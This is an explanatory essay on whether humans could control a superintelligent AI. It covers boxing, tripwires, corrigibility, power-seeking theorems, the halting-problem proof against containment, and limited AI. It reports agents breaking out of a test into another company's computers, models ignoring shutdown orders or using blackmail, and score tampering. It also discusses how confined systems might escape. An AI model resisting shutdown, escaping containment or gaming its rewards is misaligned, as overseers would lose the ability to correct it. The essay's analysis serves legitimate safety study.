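# Could humans keep control of a superintelligent AI, and would deliberately limited versions be safer?

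## What would it mean to keep a superintelligence under human control?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field that matters. People would depend on a system that could plan and argue better than they can, but they would still want to decide what it does. Philosophers and computer scientists call this the control problem. Some researchers hope to manage it by confining the system, switching it off when necessary, correcting it or supervising it. Others doubt that any of these methods would work for long, and some propose building only systems with deliberate limits.

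The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used the word for an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills and creativity in science among those fields. A chess program that beats every human is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess. A company or the scientific community does not qualify either. Each can do things that no individual can, but, as Bostrom points out, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His definition leaves open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it has any experiences. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the source of much of the field's vocabulary, keeps the idea but rewords it to require thinking far better than people do "in virtually all domains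 of interest".

Researchers do not generally count any existing system as a superintelligence, though the strongest ones have become very capable. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) puts the best score of July 2025, on an earlier version of the set, at about 5 per cent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that the same model scored 62.7 per cent under standard conditions on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. With extra OpenAI software that managed the model's working memory, the score was 99.9 per cent. The foundation does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, meaning a system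 of roughly human ability across the board, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) likens the company's technology to a research intern, able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days while people still set the priorities. An intellect far beyond the best scientists would not need people to set research priorities.

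### Agents, control and alignment

An agent is a system that chooses actions for their effect on the world, in pursuit of some goal. Saying that such a system "wants" something is shorthand for the outcomes its choices tend toward, and implies nothing about feelings. Bostrom's 1998 definition does not require a superintelligence to be an agent; one can imagine an intellect that only answers questions. Later writers often include agency, as Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) do in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. Most of the worry is about agents because, as Armstrong (2013) argues in *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI*, intelligence implies the ability to achieve goals, so a superintelligent system should be much better at achieving its goals than people are. This produces a "risky power differential", in which people should expect to lose where their goals conflict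 with the system's.

Researchers define "control" in different ways. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) collects more than thirty published definitions of the control problem and closely related problems. Some require that a system stay strictly under human control however intelligent it becomes, while others require only that it not want to do bad things. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, reduces them to the question of how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence".

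It helps to keep the two requests apart. Control is the lasting ability of people to direct, correct or stop a system, whatever the system itself would choose. Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what people intend. Yampolskiy quotes a compact formal version of alignment from Worley's *Formally Stating the AI Alignment Problem*. Let $H$ be a person and $A$ an AI system, each with a utility function that scores the available choices by how much that party prefers them. Then $A$ is aligned with $H$ over a set of choices if any two of those choices, $x$ and $y$, satisfy

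$$U_A(x) \le U_A(y) \quad \text{whenever} \quad U_H(x) \le U_H(y).$$

Under this formula, a system is aligned with a person if, wherever the person likes $y$ at least as much as $x$, the system does too. A system that is indifferent between all choices scores them equally, so it counts as aligned with everyone. The formula also compares only the two rankings and leaves out power, including whether the person or the system can stop the other.

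So a system could be aligned without being under control. Imagine one that runs a country's hospitals exactly as patients and doctors would wish, on software that no one can alter or shut down. If the designers later discover that they misjudged something, or the public changes its mind, no one can change what the system does. A system could also be under control without being aligned. Its goals might be very different from its owners', yet it might do useful work for years because they watch every channel out of its machine and hold an off switch that it cannot reach. Their control would last only as long as those safeguards worked.

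### Bostrom's two families of method

Bostrom treats the control problem as a principal-agent problem, the economists' term for cases where one party, such as an employer, needs another, such as an employee, to act in its interest. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a chapter summary for an online reading group on his book, he holds that developers cannot rely on observing an AI system's behavior. That leaves two approaches: limiting what the system can do (capability control) or shaping its goals (motivation selection). Developers do have one advantage over employers. Baumann, quoted by Yampolskiy, notes that they are free to set an artificial agent's internal structure, its goals and its dealings with the outside world. This is more clearly true of a hand-written program than of a modern neural network, which developers train and whose inner workings they can only partly read.

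Boxing, the most familiar form of capability control, means running the system in isolation with few, guarded channels to the outside. For example, the system might run on a computer that has no network connection and can only print text on one screen. The system needs some channel to be useful, and small leaks are hard to rule out.

Incentive methods give the system a reason to cooperate. The operators might reward it after each satisfactory job, perhaps in a cryptographic form that it could not award itself. Alfonseca and colleagues report Bostrom's concern that the system may not trust people to deliver the reward, or may worry that they will fail to notice when it has earned one.

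Stunting means giving the system slow hardware or poor data. A system for designing drugs, for example, might get no data about computers or human psychology. It is hard to judge how much to stunt a system, because one limited enough to be harmless may not be useful, and a strong reasoner may infer a good deal from very little data.

Tripwires are tests, hidden from the system, that trigger an automatic shutdown if it does something prohibited. For example, operators could leave a file of fake administrator passwords within its reach and cut the power the moment it opened the file.

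Motivation selection also has four varieties, listed in *Superintelligence 14*, from the same reading group. In direct specification, programmers write the rules or goals themselves. Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics are the famous example, and many of his stories show how they go wrong. Goals can fail as badly as rules. In an example that Alfonseca and colleagues take from Bostrom, a superintelligence told to maximise happiness in the world might find it more efficient to destroy all life and run fast computer simulations of happy thoughts. Domesticity gives the system goals so modest that it has no reason to act outside a small part of the world. The standard example is an oracle, which only answers questions. With indirect normativity, the designers specify a procedure for finding out what people value, such as working out what they would want if they knew more and thought faster,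 and leave the difficult reasoning to the machine. Augmentation starts with a mind whose motives are already decent, such as a computer emulation of a human brain, and makes it more intelligent.

Bostrom asks which set of the eight methods suits the situation, rather than which single method is best. Some work well together. If a system cannot leave its box and also has no wish to leave, both safeguards must fail before it gets out. A commentary on Bostrom's book, published by IEET, an institute for the ethics of emerging technologies, stresses that developers must have their methods in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it could hold a decisive advantage and might be impossible to constrain.

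Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure. *Superintelligence 13* takes a milder view, suggesting that a well-handled system under capability control might be almost as useful as one that shares its operators' goals, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation. The value of a temporary measure depends largely on whether people use the time to develop something better.

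### Telling a car to stop

Control also comes in grades. Yampolskiy sorts them with a small story about a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Grade of control | What the car does | What the passenger no longer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | Nothing, but every flaw in the order is hers to suffer |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road | The exact time and place |
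| Aligned | Guesses that she wants a restroom and drives to the first rest stop | What her order means |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at the gym, because it judges that a workout would do her good | Whether to stop, and what the trip is for |

Explicit control is the most complete and the least attractive, since a car that halts in fast traffic may kill the person it obeys. Hardly anyone would refuse the move to implicit control, which gives up a little say over timing and makes the passenger much safer. Aligned control gives up more, because the car acts on its model of the passenger, and the model can be wrong. It might drive ten minutes to a rest stop when she wanted to stop because she felt ill or saw someone hurt at the roadside. Under delegated control, the car acts without waiting for an order. She may well be healthier as a result, but the car decides where she goes.

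Yampolskiy argues that people who stay in control can give contradictory or malicious orders, while if the machine takes over, people live at its discretion. He concludes that "neither option provides control and safety". He does not think merging people with machines would solve the problem, because the human brain would become the bottleneck of the partnership and would eventually have no part in it.

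The dilemma is less strict than he suggests, because his grades describe how freely a machine interprets an order, not whether the passenger can overrule its interpretation. Suppose the car heads for the rest stop, the passenger says "No, here", and it pulls over. She has kept control in the sense that matters most, even though the car was guessing at her wishes. If it drives on because it is sure that it knows better, she has lost control, however well it guesses. Researchers call a system corrigible if it does not resist correction or shutdown. Whether a superintelligence could be corrigible is a harder question than whether it could understand what people mean.

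"Human control" also leaves open which humans have control. The passenger, the car's owner and the police might all want the power to stop the same car, and Yampolskiy remarks that if any user can control an AI system, its makers do not control it.

### Possible, likely, or knowable beforehand

People who call control impossible and people who call it feasible are often answering different questions. Control is possible in principle if some possible design would achieve it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, notes that "impossible" can mean a mathematical proof from stated axioms or merely "I can't see any way to do that", and says he uses the word in the weaker sense. A strict claim of impossibility covers every mind that anyone could ever build, so a single counterexample would disprove it. Yampolskiy, who argues for strict impossibility, answers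 that nobody has shown the problem to be solvable either. Computer scientists normally check whether a problem belongs to an unsolvable class before they spend years on it.

Whether control is likely in practice depends on time, money and care as much as on logic. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that a solution exists but nobody gets to it in time than that no solution exists. He said he would feel relaxed if there were 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failure. Baumann was more optimistic and put the chance of success at about 90 per cent on his own reasoning, or about 80 per cent after allowing for thoughtful people who disagree. But his estimate is for alignment with the operators' goals in a narrow sense, and is little evidence about control. He based it on a few promising ideas and on the money and talent he expected the problem to attract, and he made it before the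 current generation of systems.

Even if a particular system would stay under control, people might have no way to establish this before they switch it on. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will harm people, and that people may not even be able to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived. Individual programs could still be safe, and people can prove that some are. Yampolskiy gives the example of a simple tic-tac-toe program, which a programmer can verify completely from its source code.

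Much of the dispute is about how much assurance is enough. Yampolskiy concludes that people can hope for safer AI but never for AI that is 100 per cent safe, and that nothing less is acceptable when humanity's survival is at stake. One can accept the first claim and reject the second, since humanity's survival has never been guaranteed. But his demand is supported by the fact that control has to last, and small risks accumulate. If the chance of losing control were 1 per cent each year, and the years were independent, the chance of losing it within a century would be about 63 per cent.

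### The limited alternative

Yampolskiy studies the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because he reasons that anyone who can control that can control anything easier. A developer could instead build only systems that are easier to control. Limited AI is any design whose makers deliberately restrict its knowledge, goals, autonomy or effects for safety. Examples include an oracle and a system that can design drugs but has never learned how a computer network works. Limited AI can also use boxing, stunting and domesticity, which are then part of the design from the start.

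A deliberately limited AI would leave less to control, but it might not be able to do the work people want a superintelligence for. Alfonseca and colleagues think that problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change require machines with powerful sensors that take the state of the whole world as input, which is close to the opposite of a limited design. Other developers might also build unrestricted AI, meaning general, highly capable systems that act on their own without such limits. Yampolskiy expects that people will eventually have to face the hardest case as technology advances, whatever careful developers build first.

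## Why might a far more capable system escape control, and why do some researchers doubt it?

The usual case for expecting a superintelligence to escape control does not require it to be malicious or conscious, or to malfunction. It has four premises:

1. The system is an agent, so it has goals.
2. Its goals differ at least somewhat from what people intend.
3. For most goals it is useful to stay switched on and gain resources, so the system will pursue these things even where people object.
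4. In a conflict, a far more capable party usually prevails.

If all four hold, people should expect to lose control of the system, probably when they first try to correct it. In a longer version of this argument, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith holds that by 2070 companies will be able to build such systems and will have strong incentives to do so, and that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.

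The argument depends most on its third premise. Few people dispute that a system's goals will differ slightly from ours, but a slight difference may not matter. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea, which makes it misaligned but not dangerous. Such a small difference would lead to a conflict over shutting the system down only if the system also strongly pursued security and resources.

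Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of the argument, thinks its defenders are unclear about how hard agents would seek power. The argument depends on what he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. That is a stronger claim than saying that power would help with many goals, or that many agents will seek some of it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

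### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is something a system pursues because it helps with some other goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro describes a robot built only to play chess. He argues that unless its designers take special care, it will resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things because staying on and gaining computing power help it win games. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless something counteracts them.

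Bostrom's list of such goals includes survival, greater intelligence, better technology, more resources and, less obviously, keeping one's present goals. A system whose goal is to calculate digits of π can expect to calculate fewer if someone changes that goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change. This is a problem for human control because correcting a system often means changing its goals.

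Bostrom also holds that almost any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent system won't necessarily value what people value. He argues that even the π calculator would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove potential threats, which might include people. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes a shorter version of this argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

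### Counting the goals that favour staying on

A small example gives the idea some numbers. Suppose an agent's future must end in one of four states, A, B, C or D. It reaches D by letting its operators shut it down, and it can reach the other three only if it stays on. Nobody knows how the agent ranks the four, so treat every ranking as equally likely. There are $4! = 24$ rankings, and D comes top in $3! = 6$ of them. In the other 18 the agent does best by staying on:

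$$\Pr(\text{staying on is best}) = \frac{24-6}{24} = \frac{3}{4}.$$

If there were a hundred end states and still only one that followed shutdown, 99 per cent of the agents would avoid being shut down. They would do so because they prefer an end state they can reach only while running, not because any of them has a survival instinct.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, prove a much more general version. They work with Markov decision processes, which are models of an agent that moves step by step between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. The optimal policy is the rule for choosing actions that earns the most in total, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is what it earns from state $s$ when the rewards are $R$. They define the agent's power in a state as

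$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Power is how well an ideal agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite. Suppose the reward of each end state in the small example is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent gets the reward of D, which is 1/2 on average. If it stays on, it can choose the best of three end states, which is worth 3/4 on average. So by this measure, the agent has more power while it is on.

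The theorem compares two actions. It applies when the futures that one action opens up include a relabelled copy of all the futures that the other opens up, and the agent has no third way of reaching either set. For any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many of the possible shuffles of those rewards favour the action with more futures as favour the other. Researchers usually model shutdown as a state that leads only to itself, which makes it about the smallest possible set of futures, so most shuffles favour avoiding it.

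Turner and colleagues offer this as an answer to the complaint that people who worry about power-seeking are projecting human instincts onto machines, since the tendency comes from the structure of the environment. Their theorem covers most, but not all, reward functions, and it describes optimal policies, whereas the systems that companies train are not optimal. They leave extending the result to trained systems for future work, and only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats it as an open empirical question whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as undesirable at all, and notes that Turner himself has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward.

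### Training does not shuffle goals

The count depends on how we divide up the future. Suppose we distinguish between being off with memory intact, with memory erased, and with the hardware scrapped. There are now six end states, three on and three off, and the share of rankings that favour staying on falls from three quarters to a half, although nothing about the agent has changed. Thorstad makes the point with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If the agent can do nothing there but count sheep in various ways, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Either the danger has an easy fix, or a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what it would do.

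Gallow, also a philosopher, accepts for the sake of argument in *Instrumental Divergence* that a superintelligence gets its desires at random, but still finds much less convergence on the same behaviour than Bostrom did. In the four-state example, A beats D in exactly half the rankings, and so do B and C. Staying on wins overall only because it gives three chances to beat D. Gallow proves that, in general, random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two courses of action. He does find three biases, towards leaving less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later.

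Gallow uses Russian roulette to distinguish the bias towards more choices from a will to survive, which it can resemble. In the example, an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of dying and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Most possible plans begin with playing, so an agent with random desires that settles on a whole plan in advance would probably play.

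Gallow finds desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, and he grants that it might lead a system to resist a shutdown meant to change its desires. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow mentions, but sets aside, the more basic doubt that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want some arbitrary thing. Thorstad develops this doubt. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the system, though we want to know what happens given the choices they will make. He uses himself as an example. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many other ways to harm her, and most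 random rearrangements of his values would favour one of them. It does not follow that he could easily have turned out that way, because he did not get his values at random from his upbringing, just as a system does not get its values at random from training.

This is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it gives less reason to think trained goals are safe, because training can go wrong in a consistent direction. Researchers rewarded one agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these are very simple systems and that language models understand far more. When he asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But an answer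 like that is better evidence of what a model understands than of what it will do twenty hours into a difficult task, when a forbidden shortcut would finish the job.

Developers also can't simply penalise power-seeking whenever they see it. Resources, influence and persistence often help a system achieve the results that training rewards. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that such penalties could end up rewarding power-seeking that is discreet or happens where nobody is looking.

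Several philosophers take positions between Bostrom and his critics. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the idea that power is useful for most goals is partly true, but finds that in many situations no option clearly offers more power than the others, so the idea makes no prediction in those cases. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that states seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. The mathematics makes it reasonable to expect an agent with goals to have some tendency to stay switched on, but the strength of that tendency depends on what the system learns in training and can't be derived from the mathematics alone.

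### Speed, and the missing second attempt

Even a strong pull would matter little if people could always win the conflict. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that they could not, based on speed of thought alone. He described a case in which you are locked in a house, with limited contact with captors who think a million times more slowly than you do. At that ratio, you could do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds of their time. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of your own time, you could come up with helpful advice for them that would also set you free.

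Computer hardware could allow an AI to think much faster than a person. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. That ratio doesn't measure how fast a machine thinks, since one thought may take a huge number of switches, but current systems already write prose and code much faster than people do.

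Still, speed helps only with thinking. A bacterial culture grows at its own rate, and Vinge's prisoner must wait subjective years for each reply. The captors can also take a week over every message. But the prisoner can use the wait to prepare, so each message could have more thought behind it than a person could give it in a lifetime. Captors who check everything slowly lose much of the benefit of a fast adviser, and they may still miss what is wrong with the advice.

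In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that people will not be able to learn to control a superintelligence by trial and error. Engineers usually make things safe by letting them fail, studying the failures and building better versions. With a superintelligence, they argue, all the testing has to happen before the system can overpower humanity. The methods must then work once it can, under conditions nobody has been able to test, and if they fail there may be nobody left to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs.

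The argument allows that systems too weak to take over may fail in public many times before any system is strong enough to, and that people can learn from those failures. How much they can learn depends on how alike the weaker and stronger systems are. If capability grows in small steps, each generation is decent evidence about the next. MIRI expects some large steps. It points to the board game Go, where programs went within about a year from never having won a match against even the weakest human professional to never losing one against the best. Even if the steps are small, a system that behaves well only because it could not get away with misbehaving looks the same in tests as one that behaves well in general.

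### The sceptics' case

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks the fear that AI will escape control confuses intelligence with the desire to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that evolution gave people and other animals a drive to survive and, in some species, to dominate. They argue that machines, which did not evolve, will have such a drive only if somebody builds it in, and that nobody has a good reason to.

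Russell answered LeCun in an online debate the same year. He described an agent that cares only about fetching coffee, a person who might switch it off, and a button that disables the person. The agent's optimal policy is to press the button, even if it has no survival instinct. LeCun replied that the robot's interest in survival ends once it has delivered the coffee, and that only an astonishingly foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

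Russell is right that avoiding shutdown can follow from an ordinary goal, and the theorem of Turner and colleagues supports him. But LeCun's reply shifts the argument to whether designers can build all the necessary safeguards into the goal. That is hard to settle in general, because designers would have to anticipate harmful shortcuts that a cleverer system might find, or train the system to avoid shortcuts that nobody has listed.

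The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the fourth premise instead. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today can do far more than people could ten thousand years ago because they have better technology and institutions rather than better brains. Likewise, an AI system becomes powerful when someone gives it money, machinery, permissions or authority, and people can decide how much to give. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to focus on limiting and monitoring what systems can do in the world, using methods that industries already apply to dangerous equipment.

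They also doubt that anyone would give much power to a system that takes its orders far too literally. A system that took "get us more paperclips" as permission to seize factories would have failed at ordinary tasks long before anyone let it run a factory, because organisations normally want to see reliable work on small jobs before they trust a system with large ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that intelligence does not turn into power by itself, but firms may hand over authority quickly to save money or because a competitor has already done so. A record of good work on small jobs is reassuring only if the system would behave the same way when the stakes are higher. A system can also sometimes take access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke out of a test and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor's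 argument is much stronger for a system whose permissions are well maintained than for one that is better than its operators at finding holes in them.

Many critics find the scenario too speculative. An essay in the magazine Persuasion calls it a science-fiction trope. It argues that calling something intelligent is a judgment about many skills, much like calling something beautiful, rather than a measure of a quantity on which machines can overtake people. It adds that self-improvement always levels off, and that AI is more likely to save humanity, for instance by designing vaccines, than to destroy it.

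These points are weaker than they look. A system does not need high general intelligence scores to escape control, only enough skill at the few tasks that escape requires, such as planning and breaking into computers. Self-improvement may well level off, but not necessarily at the human level. MIRI notes that the width of the birth canal limits the size of the human brain, while a developer can often enlarge an AI system by connecting more chips. A technology could also produce excellent vaccines and still be hard to control.

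Narayanan and Kapoor use "speculative" more carefully, for a risk where researchers do not know whether the true probability is zero and could learn more by investigating. For a long time there was little evidence to examine. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) called the empirical evidence for power-seeking weak, and suggested that the models of the day might not be goal-directed or capable enough to show it. That may have been right, but it was an uncomfortable defence, because the same argument could explain away any absence of evidence.

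Futurism's *AI Godfather Warns That It's Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation* describes newer evidence from experiments in which models ignored clear instructions to turn off or resorted to blackmail when threatened with shutdown. It also offers a less alarming explanation, that the models are repeating patterns from their training data and are bad at following instructions.

### Why trained agents misbehave: Bengio's hypothesis

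Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, proposed a set of causal hypotheses in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026). He writes that a system "seeks" something in the sense that a plant seeks sunlight.

Developers first train a model to imitate an enormous amount of human writing. The people who wrote it had goals of their own, and they often wrote about survival and control over their circumstances, so the model picks up patterns that carry those goals. This complicates LeCun's argument, because a machine that did not evolve can still learn these patterns from the writing of people who did.

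The developers then use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. They reward the model for reasoning to correct answers, completing tasks with software tools, and behaving in ways that human raters approve of. Bengio argues that the resulting system acts as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded, even after the rewards have stopped. But approval is a vague target, and people can be flattered or fooled. TuttoTech's *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026), an Italian summary of the post, reports that he connects this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes the target. For example, an agent that can edit the file recording its score may do so instead of completing the task.

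Instrumental goals also matter to this argument, since staying in operation and gaining control are steps towards almost anything that training might reward. Larger models that train for longer are better at finding such steps, so Bengio expects the misbehaviour to become more severe as capabilities grow, unless developers change how they train their most advanced models. This is the sort of argument Thorstad asked for, because Bengio specifies what training would have to do to produce dangerous goals, without appealing to random ones.

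Researchers could also test this account. They could train copies of one model with and without reinforcement learning on long tasks, then give them all the same opportunities to cheat or to avoid replacement. If the copies behaved alike, reinforcement learning would probably not be the cause. Researchers could also remove stories about survival and escape from a model's training text. If the model trained without them resisted shutdown just as much, imitation of those stories would seem unimportant. Researchers should say beforehand how much each cause is supposed to contribute, because otherwise they could too easily rescue the account by blaming whichever cause the experiment had left in place.

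If Futurism is right that models ignore shutdown orders because they are bad at following instructions, clearer instructions should help, and better models should ignore the orders less often. Bengio instead expects more capable models to do worse things. It would be strong evidence against his view if serious misbehaviour fell steadily as models improved, provided that developers hadn't changed how they train them and the models had just as many opportunities to misbehave. The fall would have to show up in ordinary use as well as in tests, since a capable model may recognise a test.

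Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objects to how the problem is framed, arguing that calling the agents reckless excuses the company that designed, deployed and failed to contain them. She was replying to an earlier post by Bengio about the Hugging Face breach, according to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach 'deeply concerning'*. She sees deceptive behaviour as evidence of poor testing and safeguards, and wants developers to face testing duties and liability. Bengio agrees that the developers are accountable. Dignum's objection is about who should answer for the behaviour, and a company that accepted it would still need to know why its training methods keep producing agents that cheat.

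The most direct test of Bengio's explanation would be to build a capable system without training it to pursue goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes a model that learns to predict what agents will do and what will follow, with training that ignores the effects of the model's own predictions. If Bengio is right, such a model should not tend to steer events, however good its predictions become. If it started to slant its answers to bring about some outcome, the cause would be something other than training systems to pursue goals.

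## Is there a mathematical proof that a superintelligence cannot be contained?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, first circulated in 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will harm people. This limit is narrower than the title suggests, because people who want to contain a superintelligence don't have to judge every possible program.

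### The halting problem

The proof relies on a much older result about whether programs stop. A program that counts down from ten and stops at zero will finish almost at once, but if it counts up from ten instead, it will never reach zero and will run forever. For many other programs, it is hard to tell whether they will stop. You can always run the program to find out, but if it is still going after a year, you don't know whether it will ever stop.

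The halting problem asks for a single method that works for any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly decides whether the program would stop. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no such method exists. Suppose a programmer did have one, called Halt(P, I), which returns TRUE if program P stops on input I and FALSE if it runs forever. She could use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the code of any program P and does the following:

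1. Compute Halt(P, P), which is whether P would stop if someone gave it its own code as input.
2. If the result is TRUE, loop forever.
3. If the result is FALSE, stop.

Now she runs Contrary on its own code. If Halt predicts that Contrary will stop, Contrary loops forever, and if Halt predicts that Contrary will loop forever, Contrary stops. Halt is wrong either way, however she wrote it, so a program that always predicts correctly cannot exist. Mathematicians call a yes-or-no problem undecidable when no program can always finish and get every case right.

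Individual cases may still have answers. Turing worked with a very simple model of a computer, now called a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape while switching between a fixed number of internal states. Alfonseca and colleagues mention one with only five states that takes 47,176,870 steps to stop, and about 40 others that researchers believed, but had not proved, would run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration called bbchallenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. Any given method will fail on some larger machines, but people can keep finding new methods.

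In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) argues that an intelligent machine is a physical device, and that nothing in known physics lets a physical device compute what a Turing machine cannot. So even a superintelligence could not solve the halting problem, and using one superintelligence to check another would not get around the proof.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues call the system's program R and its input D, where D can be as complicated as the state of the world. They then define two functions:

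- Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people, and FALSE if it would not.
- Control(R, D) computes Harm(R, D), then blocks the program if the result is TRUE and lets it run if the result is FALSE.

Control works only as well as Harm does. To give containment its best chance, the proof assumes that someone has already defined exactly what counts as harm, which no one has done. Harm must also reach its answer without hurting anyone, so it has to predict what R would do without letting R affect the outside world.

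Next they construct a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and any input I. It has two lines:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a procedure that harms people and takes a finite time.

The first line hurts nobody, because T is only a calculation with no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm reaches the second line only if T stops. It therefore harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise does not:

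$$\mathrm{Harm}(\mathrm{HaltHarm}, (T, I)) = \mathrm{TRUE} \iff T \text{ halts on } I.$$

Anyone with a working Harm function could solve the halting problem. To find out whether T stops, they would use Harm to check whether HaltHarm is dangerous when it starts with T. Turing proved that nobody can solve the halting problem, so nobody can write Harm.

The proof is correct, but it has very little to do with harm. If we replace HarmHumans with a command to print the letter Q, the same steps prove that no program can always tell whether another program will print a Q. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that the same limit applies to ordinary software. Nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, and people use their phones anyway. The researchers reply that it is not obvious we could be as relaxed about a superintelligence. That seems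 right, but the reason for caution is what a superintelligence could do, which the theorem does not address.

The proof needs further assumptions to cover a superintelligence, R. R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program on any input. The state of the world must be able to supply any such input, and R's programming language must include HarmHumans. If R carries out whatever program it finds in its input, it can act as HaltHarm, and no checker can be right about R in every possible state of the world. The paper concludes that containment is "incomputable".

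Being able to run any program is an easy condition to meet. A laptop could do it with enough memory, and Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber could too. But the argument also needs R to do harm when the calculation stops. An accountant could work through the steps of any T by hand, and her colleagues could be confident that she wouldn't harm them when she finished, without having to solve the halting problem. Likewise, a programming language may allow a harmful command that a particular program never uses. The assumption describes a large class of systems, and the theorem shows that no single checker can work for all of them. It leaves open whether a particular system is harmless and whether its designers could prove it.

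Turing's machines also have endless tape, unlike real computers. A computer with finite memory and no outside input must eventually stop or return to a state it has already been in, so in principle an observer could always find out which by waiting long enough. This is of little practical use, because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. Time limits help more, because an operator can find out whether a program will do something in its first million steps by simulating those steps. But such a simulation won't show how a plan would affect a country over ten years.

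### Could we tell that a superintelligence had arrived?

Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that people might not know when a superintelligent machine had arrived. The mathematician Henry Rice published the theorem in 1953. He proved that if some programs have a particular property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs compute, then no general method can decide which programs have it. For example, no general method can decide whether a password checker accepts exactly one password. Alfonseca and colleagues treat "display superintelligence" as another such property.

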